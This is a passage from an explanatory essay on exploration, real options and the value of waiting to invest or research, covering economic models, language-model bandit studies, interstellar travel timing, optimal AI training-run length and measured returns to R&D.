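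So even Bostrom's singleton might leave a better technology undiscovered because early tests of it went badly. It might then use the worse method for billions of years, and its losses could be large. If it is very patient, however, those potential losses are also a strong reason to keep testing. It could also test many methods at once, which the standard bandit model doesn't allow.

### Do language models explore enough?

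Several groups have tested language models on this kind of choice, and in many of the tests the models explored too little. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model had to choose repeatedly between two other agents with unknown success rates. Current models explored poorly even in this simple setting. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports that models' prior associations with the options' names biased their exploration. Two models with 8 billion parameters explored too little to be useful in the study, so the researchers replaced them with larger ones.

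Sticking with one option is not always an error, however. In one test in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model chose between two equally good options, so they lost nothing by staying with one. Under the settings that allowed the least randomness, they switched after a loss only 3 to 9 percent of the time. When one option was better, they chose it at least 95 percent of the time under the same settings.

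*Explore or Confirm?* (2026) gave five newer models a test that looks more like research, in which they ordered noisy measurements of many candidates and then picked one. Three of the models used too many measurements on candidates they had already tested, while GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. An aid called the Menu sharply reduced the repeated testing and led the three models to better candidates. But repeated measurements are useful when results are noisy, and the Menu also made these models worse at picking the best of the candidates they had measured. When the researchers gave the Menu to all five models on a task built from real protein data, almost all of the improvement came from finding better candidates.

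Models also tend to act on what they already know instead of asking. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tested how models respond when they have good evidence about a user's preferences, weak evidence, or evidence that the user has since contradicted. Models relied mainly on the existing evidence in 83 percent of responses when it was good and 59 percent when it was weak. They relied mainly on asking the user in only 7 and 18 percent, respectively. Asking a question takes far less effort than a research project, so saving effort is hard to defend as the reason models ask so rarely.

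Training can help, but not always by making models explore more. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) reports that current models explore unfamiliar simulated environments poorly, and that training them explicitly to explore helps them complete tasks there. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) found that models trained on bandit problems could earn about as much reward as standard bandit algorithms, but that the improvement came largely from more sophisticated ways of exploiting what they had already learned.

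In these tests, a model makes quick choices that use few resources, and someone else supplies the options. A model might explore too little in them but still start a long research project if a user asked for one, or explore well but never think of inventing a new option.

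## Irreversible spending and the value of keeping a choice open

An agent in a bandit problem can drop one project for another and lose only the time it has spent. Much spending on new technology is harder to undo. A firm that builds a factory for a new product can't get its money back if nobody wants the product, since the factory is worth little to anyone else. If the firm can wait and expects to learn something useful in the meantime, waiting may be better, even if building now has a positive net present value.

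In economics, a real option is the right, but not the obligation, to make, delay or abandon an investment later. An agent that invests now gives up its option to delay, and should count the value of that option as part of the investment's cost. But an agent that starts a research project also gains the option to abandon it if the early results are bad. Uncertainty can therefore be a reason to wait or to start, depending mostly on whether the agent can learn more just by waiting or only through its own work.

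### A good investment that should wait a year

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will change to either $150 or $50, with equal chances, and then stay there. The interest rate is 10 percent.

If the firm builds now, its expected sales are worth $1,100 today, so the net present value is $300. If it waits a year and builds only if the price goes up, the net present value is $386. Waiting is worth $86 more, even though the firm loses a year of sales. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because the lost sales would matter more than the protection against a fall in price.

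The size of the good outcome doesn't affect whether the firm should wait. If the price could rise to $500 instead of $150, both plans would gain the same amount and waiting would still be $86 better. The firm waits to avoid building a factory that it would regret, so the value of waiting depends on how likely the bad outcome is and how bad it would be. In Weitzman's search problem, by contrast, the order of projects depends on their good outcomes.

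### Waiting for twice the cost

In reality, news about an investment keeps coming. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, studied an investment whose value changes randomly all the time, so the agent never reaches a point where it has learned everything. The agent can invest whenever it likes, but cannot undo the decision. If the investment costs a fixed amount I, the agent should wait until its value reaches

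V* = I × b / (b − 1),

where

b = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √[((r − δ)/σ² − 1/2)² + 2r/σ²].

Here r is the interest rate and σ is the volatility, the standard deviation of the yearly percentage change in the investment's value. The payout rate, δ, is the share of that value the agent gives up each year by not owning the investment, such as the rent from an apartment building the agent hasn't built.

If the interest and payout rates are both 4 percent and the volatility is 20 percent, b is 2, so the agent should invest only when the value is at least twice the cost. The American stock market has about the same volatility, so 20 percent is not extreme. The threshold falls to 1.4 times the cost at 10 percent volatility and rises to 2.8 times at 30 percent.

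An agent that invests somewhat too early loses little. When the value is 1.5 times the cost, investing immediately gains 0.5 times the cost, while the option to wait is worth 0.56 times the cost. The loss is larger when the value only just covers the cost, because investing then gains nothing, while the option is worth a quarter of the cost.

Greater uncertainty thus makes an opportunity more valuable but makes the agent slower to use it. In the mid-1980s, when oil prices fell and became harder to predict, oil companies paid more than ever for offshore leases, which gave them the right to drill, but spent less on developing oil fields. Pindyck thinks the effect of uncertainty helps explain both changes.

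The same reasoning applies to irreversible harm. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued in 1974 that when development would permanently destroy a natural environment, the chance of learning more about its value is a reason to hold back. The working-paper version of *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) gives the example of a canal through Everglades National Park. The government can always build the canal later, but it can't restore the park afterward, so it should build only if the benefits exceed the costs by some margin.

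### When only work brings news

In these cases, the agent learns at least as much by waiting as by investing. In research, the agent often has to invest to learn. A drug company, for example, has to test its drug to find out whether it works.

In his 1992 paper on uncertain costs, Pindyck separates two kinds of uncertainty. Technical uncertainty is about how much time, effort and material a project will take, and the agent resolves it only by doing the work. Input-cost uncertainty is about the prices of labor and materials, or regulations that change how much of them the project needs. These prices and regulations change whether or not the agent is working.

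His example of technical uncertainty is a project with a prize of $2.80. The agent pays $1 for the first phase. There is an even chance that this finishes the project, and an even chance that it needs a second phase costing $4. The expected cost of completing the project is $3, so its simple net present value is minus $0.20, and an agent that had to commit to both phases in advance should refuse. But an agent that can stop after the first phase should start. If the second phase is necessary, it should give up, because $4 is more than the prize. It therefore spends $1 for an even chance of $2.80, an average gain of $0.40.

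Pindyck's example of input-cost uncertainty is a project that costs $3 now and pays a prize of $3.20. Next period the cost will be either $2 or $4, with equal probability, and the interest rate is zero. Investing now gains $0.20, while waiting and investing only if the cost falls gains $0.60 on average. This project should therefore wait even though its simple value is positive, unlike the project with a negative simple value, which should start immediately.

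Many projects involve both kinds of uncertainty. Pindyck calculated the highest expected cost at which an agent should start, for a prize of 10, a spending limit of 2 a year and an interest rate of 5 percent. In millions of dollars, some of his results are:

| | Input costs stay the same | Input costs have a volatility of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| No technical uncertainty | $8.9 million | $4.9 million |
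| Standard deviation of total cost equal to expected cost | $13.8 million | $7.6 million |

When technical uncertainty is high and input costs are steady, the agent should start a project that it expects to cost more than the prize is worth. But moderate uncertainty about input costs is enough to cancel this effect. Pindyck concludes that uncertainty probably discourages most large industrial projects, and that research and development (R&D) is the exception because its technical uncertainty is so large.

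Nuclear power plants show how strong the effect of input costs can be. In 1982, a kilowatt of nuclear capacity was worth about $2,000 and had an average expected cost of $1,435. Pindyck finds that a plant was worth building at up to $1,550 per kilowatt, allowing for about ten years of construction but not for uncertainty, so the average plant qualified. But after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, regulators kept changing what plants had to include. If this gave costs a volatility of 7 percent, the limit fell to between $1,251 and $1,293, depending on the technical uncertainty, and utilities should usually have waited. At 20 percent volatility, the limit fell below $900, and utilities should have stopped work even on plants that were 40 percent complete. This assumes that they could stop for free and resume later.

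An agent deciding whether to do research should consider what it would learn by waiting. It can often learn from other people's research, but Bostrom's singleton would have no rivals to learn from. It would find out whether an invention was feasible mostly by working on it, so uncertainty about feasibility is usually a reason for it to start.

### Research in stages

In Pindyck's examples, the agent knows what the prize is worth. *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (Roberts and Weitzman, 1981) considers an agent that is unsure what the prize is worth and learns more with each stage it pays for. The agent gets the prize only if it completes every stage, but it can quit at any time.

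Suppose the agent expects the remaining stages to cost C, and its estimate of the benefit follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. Let Y be a random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and the same standard deviation. The agent should continue as long as

C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ m].

The right-hand side is the average of Y over the cases in which Y is at least m. It rises with m, so there is a lowest expected benefit at which the agent should go on. If the remaining cost is $10 million, that minimum depends on the uncertainty as follows:

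| Standard deviation of the benefit | Lowest expected benefit at which to continue |
|---|---|
| None | $10 million |
| $5 million | $7.9 million |
| $10 million | $3.0 million |
| $12.5 million | about zero |
| $20 million | minus $10 million |

In the last row, the agent doesn't expect to lose $10 million by continuing, because it would quit before the end if it saw that the benefit would be negative. This can happen if, for example, the new technology turns out worse than the one it would replace. The agent pays for the next stage because the results might be much better than it expects.

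The formula requires the agent's uncertainty to shrink in proportion to the remaining cost, so that when half the cost is left, half the standard deviation is too. Roberts and Weitzman chose this partly for convenience, because little was known about how research reduces uncertainty. They mention one economist who thought uncertainty falls faster than the remaining cost and another who thought the opposite was often true. If an agent learns nothing until the last dollar is spent, the right to quit is useless and the simple net present value is correct. The right to quit is worth more when the agent learns early, which favors research plans that begin by testing the most doubtful part of an invention, even when that isn't the natural place to start.

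### What patience does to each option

More patient investors, who have lower discount rates, have more reason to wait. McDonald and Siegel find that when volatility is 20 percent and value is not expected to grow, investing now is justified at an interest rate of 2 percent only if the investment is worth at least 2.62 times its cost. At 5 percent, the required ratio falls to 1.86. The opportunity might also suddenly become worthless, perhaps because someone else introduces a better product. A 3 percent yearly risk of this would be added to the discount rate, so it would also lower the ratio from 2.62 to 1.86.

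These ratios assume a fixed present value for the investment, but impatience reduces that value too. To include both effects, suppose an agent can buy an invention for $6,000, start using it immediately and keep using it forever. The yearly saving has a volatility of 20 percent and no expected growth.

| Discount rate | Required ratio of value to cost | Yearly saving at which net present value is zero | Yearly saving at which to invest |
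|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.62 | $120 | $314 |
| 4% | 2.00 | $240 | $480 |
| 10% | 1.56 | $600 | $935 |
| 20% | 1.37 | $1,200 | $1,644 |

The patient agent requires a higher ratio of value to cost before it invests, but a much smaller yearly saving is enough to reach that ratio. As its discount rate approaches zero, the required ratio grows without limit, while the required saving falls toward $120 a year. Patience therefore increases the value of waiting but doesn't make an agent less likely to adopt a lasting invention.

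Pindyck finds that higher interest rates raise the required ratio. This seems to contradict McDonald and Siegel because he holds the payout rate fixed, so the investment's expected growth has to rise with the interest rate. There is no reason for expected growth to rise just because an agent becomes less patient.

Patience also increases the value of starting research that the agent can abandon. Suppose each period in Pindyck's two small examples lasts five years. In one example, the agent pays $1 at the start and any prize arrives five years later, and the research is worthwhile at discount rates below about 7 percent. In the other, the prize arrives as soon as the agent pays, and the agent should wait for news about the cost unless its discount rate is above about 25 percent. An agent with a rate of 15 percent should therefore decline the research in the first example and wait in the second.

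The two cases differ most when the agent doesn't discount. With only technical uncertainty, Pindyck shows that the more uncertain the cost is, the higher the expected cost the agent should accept. When the standard deviation equals the expected cost, it should start a project with an expected cost of up to 1.5 times the prize. With only input-cost uncertainty, it should never start, because it can always wait for the cost to fall closer to zero. In practice, a deadline or a risk of shutdown would presumably stop it from waiting forever.

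### Why an agent might start late

Rötzer (2015), in *Now Or Never*, found that an agent's willingness to begin research can rise before it falls as a deadline approaches, though one would expect a steady decline. In his model, a firm receives 3,000 if it completes a project within 20 periods and nothing if it doesn't. It can spend up to 505 per period, of which 5 goes on upkeep, such as retaining trained staff. If it pays only the upkeep, the project makes no progress, but the firm still gets new information about the remaining cost. The firm discounts at 5 percent per period.

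With no uncertainty and plenty of time, the firm would do the work if the remaining cost were below 2,601. With the amount of uncertainty Rötzer chose, it initially works at full speed only if it expects the remaining cost to be below 1,934. Between 1,934 and 4,481 it pays the upkeep and waits, and above 4,481 it abandons the project.

As the deadline approaches, the limit for active work rises to a peak of 2,361, about 22 percent higher than at the start. Rötzer places such peaks near the point where the firm has just enough time to do the most work it would accept if there were no uncertainty, which here is about five periods before the end. After that, the limit falls, but the firm will still sometimes work at full speed on a project it can complete in time only if the cost turns out lower than expected.

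Sunk costs don't explain this, since the calculation ignores them. Early on, the firm can pay 5 per period to wait and see whether the expected cost falls, instead of 505 to press ahead. As time runs out, waiting loses value faster than the active project does. The peak appears only if the cost is uncertain and the firm has much more time than the work requires, and it is more pronounced when uncertainty is greater.

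The result also depends on the firm learning something while it waits. Rötzer calls the uncertainty in his model technical, but under Pindyck's definition a firm learns nothing about technical difficulty unless it is working. Such a firm would have no reason to hold back at first, so its willingness to work should not rise later. Rötzer's effect is more plausible for a project whose cost depends on outside events. An agent with such a project could appear uninterested in research for years and then begin it in a hurry.

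### Do firms use these options?

McGrath and Nerkar (2004), in *Real Options Reasoning and a New Look at the R&D Investment Strategies*, examined the patents of 31 large drug firms from 1979 to 1995. They looked at each firm's first patents in technical areas new to it. Since a first patent might be luck, they took a second in the same area as evidence that the firm had chosen to keep a line of research open. The firms took out 7,654 first patents, and 4,013 of these led to a second during the period.

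Firms were more likely to follow up a patent if it had a broader scope. The rate at which they took out a second patent was about 3.4 percent higher for each additional technological class the first one covered. McGrath and Nerkar treat scope as a measure of how widely the possible results vary, and options are worth more when results vary more. Firms were less likely to follow up if they had already entered many other areas. Every 100 earlier entries lowered the rate by about 23 percent, perhaps because the firms were busy developing the options they already had.

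Competition also encouraged firms, with ten additional competitors in an area raising the rate by about 6 percent. A further analysis suggested that this effect weakens as the number of competitors grows and reverses at around 150, but few areas had that many. Competitors' patents may have shown that an area was promising, which is another way for a firm to learn without doing the work itself.

These findings are consistent with firms thinking in terms of options, but most have simpler explanations. A broad patent may be more valuable on average, in which case an ordinary net present value calculation would also favor following it up. A firm that has entered many areas may have no scientists left for another. McGrath and Nerkar acknowledge that their measure of scope is crude and that they did not test whether options explain the firms' choices better than conventional investment rules.

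Bloom (2007) argues that when the whole economy becomes less predictable, firms grow cautious about changing their research spending in either direction, so they raise or cut it by less than they otherwise would. Changing the rate of research is costly, for instance because a laboratory has to hire and train people, so an uncertain firm prefers to leave its spending as it is.

Crouzet and Eberly (2026), in *R&D Uncertainty and Cycles*, find that private R&D in the United States from 1950 to 2024 followed the ups and downs of the economy much less closely than spending on equipment and buildings did, and they offer an explanation based on Pindyck's model. The quarterly correlation with output was 0.45 for R&D and 0.73 for equipment and buildings. As a share of output, R&D rose in the recessions of 1982, 1990, 2008 and 2020. Among listed companies, most of the variation came from changes within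 firms, so the steadiness of the total doesn't simply reflect some firms taking over research that others had dropped.

Uncertainty usually rises in recessions. Crouzet and Eberly argue that this leads firms to postpone building factories, because they can learn about future costs by waiting, but gives them a reason to continue research, because they can find out whether a project works only by working on it. When a project involves both kinds of uncertainty, the effect depends on the mix. The data fit this account, but the correlations are with output, not uncertainty, and Bloom's theory also predicts steady research spending. A period when firms were expanding their research as uncertainty rose would help distinguish the two theories. Bloom's predicts that the expansion would slow, while Crouzet and Eberly's predicts that firms would start more projects that they can learn about only by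 working on them.

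## Waiting for technology that others are improving

An agent can gain by waiting if other people are improving the tools it needs, even if it knows exactly what will happen. A firm that puts off building a factory, by contrast, is usually waiting for news, such as next year's prices. If computers keep getting faster, a computation that would take ten years on today's machine may finish sooner if the agent waits three years to buy its machine. The wait calculation determines when waiting leads to an earlier finish.

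### When to start

Suppose a task would take N years with today's means, and the speed of the best available means grows exponentially at a continuous rate g. An agent that waits s years, then starts with the best means of that time and sticks with them, finishes after

s + N × e^(−gs)

years. The first term is the wait and the second is the work. If the agent puts off starting by one day, it loses a day but shortens the work by about g × N days. Waiting therefore pays if g × N is more than 1, which means that N is more than 1/g. At a growth rate of 5 percent, only tasks of more than twenty years are worth delaying. At 50 percent, the limit is two years.

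An agent with a longer task should keep waiting until another day's delay would save exactly one day of work. The best wait is

s* = (1/g) × ln(gN).

By then the task takes 1/g, however long it would have taken at the beginning. So the agent should start as soon as the task would take 1/g or less.

An agent's patience doesn't affect when it should start if it gets nothing until the task is finished and has no reason to avoid the work itself. An agent that discounts at 20 percent a year and one that discounts at 1 percent both want to finish as early as possible, and so does an agent that might be shut down. If the agent does have a reason to avoid the work, waiting becomes more attractive, because better tools also reduce the amount of work. An agent that dislikes a month of work as much as a month of delay should wait until the task would take half of 1/g.

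### Slow computers

The best-known version of this calculation is in a partly joking 1999 paper by Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, so the growth rate g is ln 2 / 18, or 0.0385 a month, and 1/g is 26 months. A calculation that would take less than 26 months on a computer bought today finishes soonest if it starts immediately. A 41-month calculation finishes about three months sooner if the researcher waits a year before buying the computer.

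| Time the job would take on today's computer | Best wait | Total time until it is finished |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | none | 12 months |
| 26 months | none | 26 months |
| 41 months | 12 months | 38 months |
| 10 years | 3.3 years | 5.5 years |
| 100 years | 8.3 years | 10.5 years |

Waiting saves a great deal of time on very long jobs, since making a job ten times as long adds only five years to the total time, including the wait. It saves little on jobs close to the threshold. For example, the best time to start a 30-month job is nearly four months from now, but waiting until then saves only about nine days.

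The calculation also assumes that the agent can buy only one computer. If it already owns one and can move half-finished work to a newer machine later, it loses nothing by starting now.

### Slow starships

A spacecraft on its way to another star is hard to replace with a better one. A crew that leaves today might arrive to find that people who left later in a faster ship had got there first. Each generation therefore has a reason to leave the journey to the next. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, calls this the incentive trap and shows that waiting eventually stops being worthwhile. If growth is steady, one departure date is better than any earlier or later one.

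Kennedy's example is a trip to Barnard's Star, about six light-years away. According to *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (Heller, 2017), Kennedy assumed growth of 1.4 percent a year and found that the earliest possible arrival was 712 years after 2006.

How much of that time the ship spends traveling depends on what grows by 1.4 percent a year. If it is speed, speed doubles every 50 years and the best voyage lasts 72 years, so the ship leaves after about 640 years. But Heller also gives Kennedy's doubling time for speed as 100 years, which would mean growth of 0.7 percent a year, a voyage of 144 years, and a departure after about 570 years. The two growth rates would be consistent if the 1.4 percent referred to the energy available for the flight. Well below the speed of light, an object's speed rises with the square root of its kinetic energy, so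 speed would grow about half as fast as energy.

Heller thinks that both figures are too low. The first steam locomotive moved at about 1 meter per second in 1804, and the Voyager 1 probe was leaving the Solar System at about 17,000 meters per second in 2015. Steady growth between those two speeds would be 4.72 percent a year, or a doubling every 15 years, which makes 1/g about 22 years. If a trip would take 100 years with today's technology, the best plan is to wait 33 years and arrive 55 years from now. Once a trip would take about 20 years, waiting longer only delays arrival.

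Speeds can't keep doubling as they approach the speed of light, so Heller repeated the calculation with steady growth in a probe's energy. For Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system at 4.3 light-years away, the best time to leave is when probes can reach 19.6 percent of the speed of light. This almost matches the 20 percent planned for Breakthrough Starshot, a project to push tiny probes with Earth-based lasers. More distant stars are worth a longer wait. A probe launched at 20 percent of light speed would need 83 years to reach 70 Ophiuchi, 16.6 light-years away. A probe launched after another 25 years of growth could travel at 57 percent of light speed and arrive 54 years after the first one left.

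The growth rate is the weak part of this calculation. Commenters on *The Incentive Trap* (2017), a Centauri Dreams article about Heller's paper, objected that horses were already far faster than the first locomotive. Starting from a horse galloping at 45 miles per hour would reduce the growth rate to about 3.2 percent and raise the threshold from 22 years to 31. Another commenter pointed out that Voyager dates from the 1970s and that spacecraft leaving Earth have hardly become faster since the 1960s. If speeds have stopped growing, nobody gains by waiting. Heller does not claim that the trend will continue, and notes that Starshot's planned speed is about 150 years ahead of the trend.

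One reader also suggested that, during a 20-year flight, engineers might build telescopes in the Solar System that take better pictures of the star's planets than the probe could. An agent that wants pictures should therefore also consider how fast telescopes are improving.

### The longest sensible training run

Developers of large AI models face a similar choice. Training a model can take months, and a developer that wants to finish by a certain date has to decide when to begin. An early start gives the chips more time to run, while a late start allows the developer to use better chips and better training methods. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, looked for the start that gets the most useful computing out of a fixed budget. If the run starts at time S and ends at time T, the amount is proportional to

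e^(gS) × (T − S).

This is greatest when the run lasts 1/g, the same threshold as before. A longer run would do worse than one that started later and finished on the same day.

The limit depends on which kinds of progress the developer is waiting for. Sevilla and colleagues found a limit of 3.6 years if only hardware improves, 1.2 years if software also improves, and 6.5 months if budgets grow too. But a growing budget is a weak reason to wait if the developer can start now and add chips as the money comes in.

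Epoch AI, the research organization that published the model, has since updated the estimate and left budgets out for this reason. The new estimate assumes that each year hardware gives 1.35 times as much computing per dollar and better software makes a given amount of computing three times as useful. The combined growth rate is ln 1.35 + ln 3, or about 1.4 a year, so the limit is 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. The length of the largest training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020. At that pace, they would reach the limit around May 2027, and developers would then need more chips, rather than more time, to keep increasing the size of their runs.

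Software matters most in this calculation and is the hardest part to measure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of the yearly gain, ranging from 2.8-fold to fourfold. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. They found a 12-fold gain from better data and 3.7-fold from better model designs. If these multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or only about 1.9-fold a year.

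| Yearly gain from software | Longest sensible run |
|---|---|
| 1.9 times | 13 months |
| 2.8 times | 9 months |
| 3 times | 8.6 months |
| 4 times | 7 months |
| 9 times | 5 months |

A developer doesn't lose much by missing the best run length. If the best length is 8.6 months, a three-month run that ends on the same day gets two-thirds as much useful computing for the same money, and a 17-month run gets about three-quarters.

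A 2023 comparison of the model with 95 past training runs found little sign that developers choose the length of their runs this way. On average, they used chips released two and a half years earlier, which gave them about half the computing per dollar of the best ones available. Runs on better chips were also no shorter, although one would expect them to be if developers had been delaying runs to get those chips. The longest run lasted six months, which is within most versions of the limit, but almost any reason for keeping runs short would have had the same result.

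Longer runs also got much more computing per dollar, so most developers could apparently have gained by training for longer. But this comparison counts the full price of the chips against a single run. Developers can use the chips for other work afterward, so a short run is less wasteful than the comparison implies. Developers seem to care more about how much a model is still improving and what they would lose by releasing it later. The limit may still hold as an upper bound, but it poorly describes how developers decide how long to train.

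### What faster progress does to the limit

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of how well its models predict text from its own code after pretraining, the stage of training before reinforcement learning. Pachocki (2026) regards this as a key measure of progress in AI in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Cotra and Denain (2026) used the figures to estimate how progress has changed in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organization METR. The measure, log-perplexity, falls as predictions improve. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

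If software progress sped up by the same factor, the limit on the length of training runs would drop from 8.6 months to about six weeks. A developer planning a three-month run would then get a better model by the same date if it waited six weeks and started with much better methods.

The data alone don't establish this, however. Log-perplexity also falls when a developer spends more on computing, and a given fall doesn't correspond to a fixed saving. The earlier rate was also unusually low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may come from how OpenAI measured it, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

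OpenAI's models improved a great deal during those years, mostly through later stages of training. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not measure what models learn from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time developers introduced reasoning models, well before February 2026. Overall progress has therefore probably been less uneven than progress in pretraining.

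In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers an ordinary explanation for the jump. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and used computing power it had not been able to use before. If this is right, some of the recent speed is temporary. If the rate of software progress has doubled, from a threefold to a ninefold gain a year, the limit would be about five months, which is still longer than the three to four months that, according to gw, outsiders usually estimate for the largest runs.

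Whether a developer should wait depends on how fast methods will improve from now on. The developer has reason to wait if a breakthrough is about to happen, but once it has happened, they can use it immediately and so have reason to start.

### Jumps, slowdowns and lost lessons

The simple rule assumes smooth growth, but chips and spacecraft improve in jumps. If speed will double in J months, waiting for the jump saves time only if the task would take more than 2 × J months at the current speed. Suppose computers double in speed every 18 months, all at once. Just after a new model comes out, waiting for the next one saves time only on jobs of more than 36 months. A month before the next model, waiting saves time on any job longer than two months. The simple rule gives a threshold of 26 months in both cases, so an agent that knows the release date should ignore that rule.

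Growth can also slow down or stop. At the rate Epoch AI gives for AI hardware, the threshold for a calculation that depends only on hardware is 40 months, compared with 26 in 1999. The owner of the 41-month job should now wait only about five weeks instead of a year. A year's wait saves only about three months if growth continues, but delays the result by a year if growth has stopped without the owner noticing. So the owner shouldn't commit to the full year if the chance that growth has stopped is more than about one in five. Checking progress along the way reduces this risk. Kennedy similarly argues that fear of being overtaken is a poor reason to stay at home, because leaving early may turn out better if growth rates change. He also thinks a sudden leap in travel technology big enough to justify waiting is unlikely.

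An agent that waits also misses what it would learn by working, but it can often do a good deal of preparation before it begins the main effort. If the owner of the 41-month job spends the year testing the program on an old computer and finds a way to cut the calculation by 10 percent, the final run will take about 23 months instead of 26. The genome committee made a similar choice in 1988, when it postponed large-scale sequencing but asked for pilot projects and immediate mapping.

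The most serious problem with waiting is that somebody has to make the improvements. Computer makers pay for new designs partly by selling existing ones, so progress might slow if everyone with a long calculation put off buying a computer. If the doubling time rose from 18 months to 36, the owner of the 41-month job would finish about three and a half months later by waiting a year than by starting at once. But no single customer has much effect on the growth rate, so each may still have reason to wait, much as a firm may have reason to let its rivals pay for research. The speeds that Heller describes rose because people kept building trains and planes that others soon overtook.

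### When there is nobody to wait for

Bostrom's singleton has no rivals, and it may also have nobody else to improve its tools. If its tools improve only when it works on them, its growth rate while it waits is zero, so it should never simply wait. It has to choose between starting the task and doing research.

The same formula can also apply when an agent does the research itself. Suppose its research would double its speed every 18 months, but it can't work on the task in the meantime. If the task would take less than 26 months at its current speed, the agent should start the task right away. Otherwise, it should do research until the task would take 26 months. For a task that would take 100 years, that means more than eight years of research. Unlike waiting, research uses labor and materials, so the agent's patience and the cost of the research matter again.

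An AI system has much less to gain from its own research when human researchers are already improving the technology. Suppose it has a 41-month task, computers are doubling in speed every 18 months, and its full-time research would raise that growth rate by a tenth. Its best plan would be to do research for about 13 months before starting the task, but it would finish only about five weeks sooner than if it did no research and waited a year to start. If it had even a slight preference for avoiding effort, it should leave the research to others. An agent that could double the growth rate would have a stronger reason to help, since it would finish about 10 months sooner than by waiting.

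The exponential formula may also overstate the benefit of research, because later improvements can be harder to find than early ones. Suppose an agent has a task that would take 100 years at its current speed, and research initially raises that speed by 50 percent a year. If the growth stays exponential, the agent can finish in just under ten years, including the research. If its speed instead rises by the same absolute amount each year, it should spend 12 years on research and will finish in 26 years total. In both cases research is worth starting only if the task would take more than two years without it, because this threshold depends on the early rate of progress. The later rate affects how much time the agent saves.

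## What research has returned, and after how long

The examples so far have assumed what research costs and how much it improves an agent's methods. Economists have tried for more than sixty years to measure both for real research and development (R&D). They mostly find that R&D has been a very good investment for society and a fairly good one for the firms that pay for it. But their estimates vary widely, and the benefits of basic research can take decades to arrive.

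"Rate of return" has two meanings in this literature. One is the internal rate of return, the discount rate at which an investment breaks even. Many studies instead report the extra output per year from one more dollar of research. In this second sense, a return of 20 percent means 20 cents of extra output a year for as long as the new knowledge stays useful.

### Ways of estimating the return

The most common method treats knowledge as an input to production, alongside labor and machinery. Economists estimate an equation such as

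ln Y = a + α ln C + β ln L + γ ln K,

where Y is a firm's output, C its physical capital, L its labor and K its stock of knowledge. They construct K by adding up past R&D spending and subtracting an allowance for knowledge that has gone out of date. The coefficient γ is the percentage by which output rises when K grows by 1 percent, and multiplying it by Y/K gives the yearly return on a dollar of research. Hall, Mairesse and Mohnen (2009), in *Measuring the Returns to R&D*, surveyed dozens of such studies and found that estimates of γ center on about 0.08. If a firm's stock of knowledge is worth 40 percent of a year's output, each dollar of research then earns it 0.08/0.4, or 20 cents a year.

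These estimates can be too high because firms that are already growing may spend more on research, and because a new scientific opportunity can raise both research and output at many firms at once. They can also be too low because most studies look for effects almost immediately after the spending and miss benefits that come later.

Economists also disagree about how fast knowledge loses its value to a firm. In an earlier paper also titled *Measuring the Returns to R&D*, Hall (2005) tried two methods on American manufacturers. One implied almost no loss and the other a loss of 20 to 40 percent a year. Suppose a dollar of research earns 20 cents in the first year and the discount rate is 5 percent. If the earnings shrink by 15 percent a year, the usual assumption, they are worth 0.20/(0.15 + 0.05), or $1, and the firm breaks even. With no shrinkage they would be worth $4, and at 30 percent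 only 57 cents. In many studies, assuming faster decay also raises the estimate of the first year's earnings, which partly offsets the difference.

Natural experiments are better at separating cause from effect because they use changes in research spending that had nothing to do with how productive firms were about to become. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) examined every significant change since the Second World War in the research budgets of five American agencies, including NASA and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and estimated how business productivity responded over the next 15 years. They put the return on nondefense research at 140 to 210 percent in the December 2025 version of the paper and at 150 to 300 percent in an earlier version.

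A rough calculation shows why this figure is so high. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that 1 percent more nondefense research capital raises business output by about 0.06 percent. That capital is worth only 3.9 percent of a year's gross domestic product (GDP), so a 1 percent increase equals 0.039 percent of GDP. If business output is treated as the whole of GDP, each extra dollar of research capital adds 0.06/0.039, or about $1.50, to output each year.

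The main weakness of this method is that governments have rarely changed research budgets by much. Many of the biggest changes were at NASA, and leaving those out gives similar results with much more uncertainty. Bigger research budgets were also followed by more spending on schools, roads and power systems, which raises productivity too. Fieldhouse and Mertens removed this effect but had to take its size from other studies. Their results for defense research were inconclusive.

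Economists have also added up the costs and benefits of individual inventions. Hall and colleagues describe case studies in which the internal rate of return was about 12 percent for polio research and 35 to 40 percent for hybrid corn. But people tend to study successful inventions, so an agent starting a project also has to account for the chance of failure.

### From economic growth to a return on research

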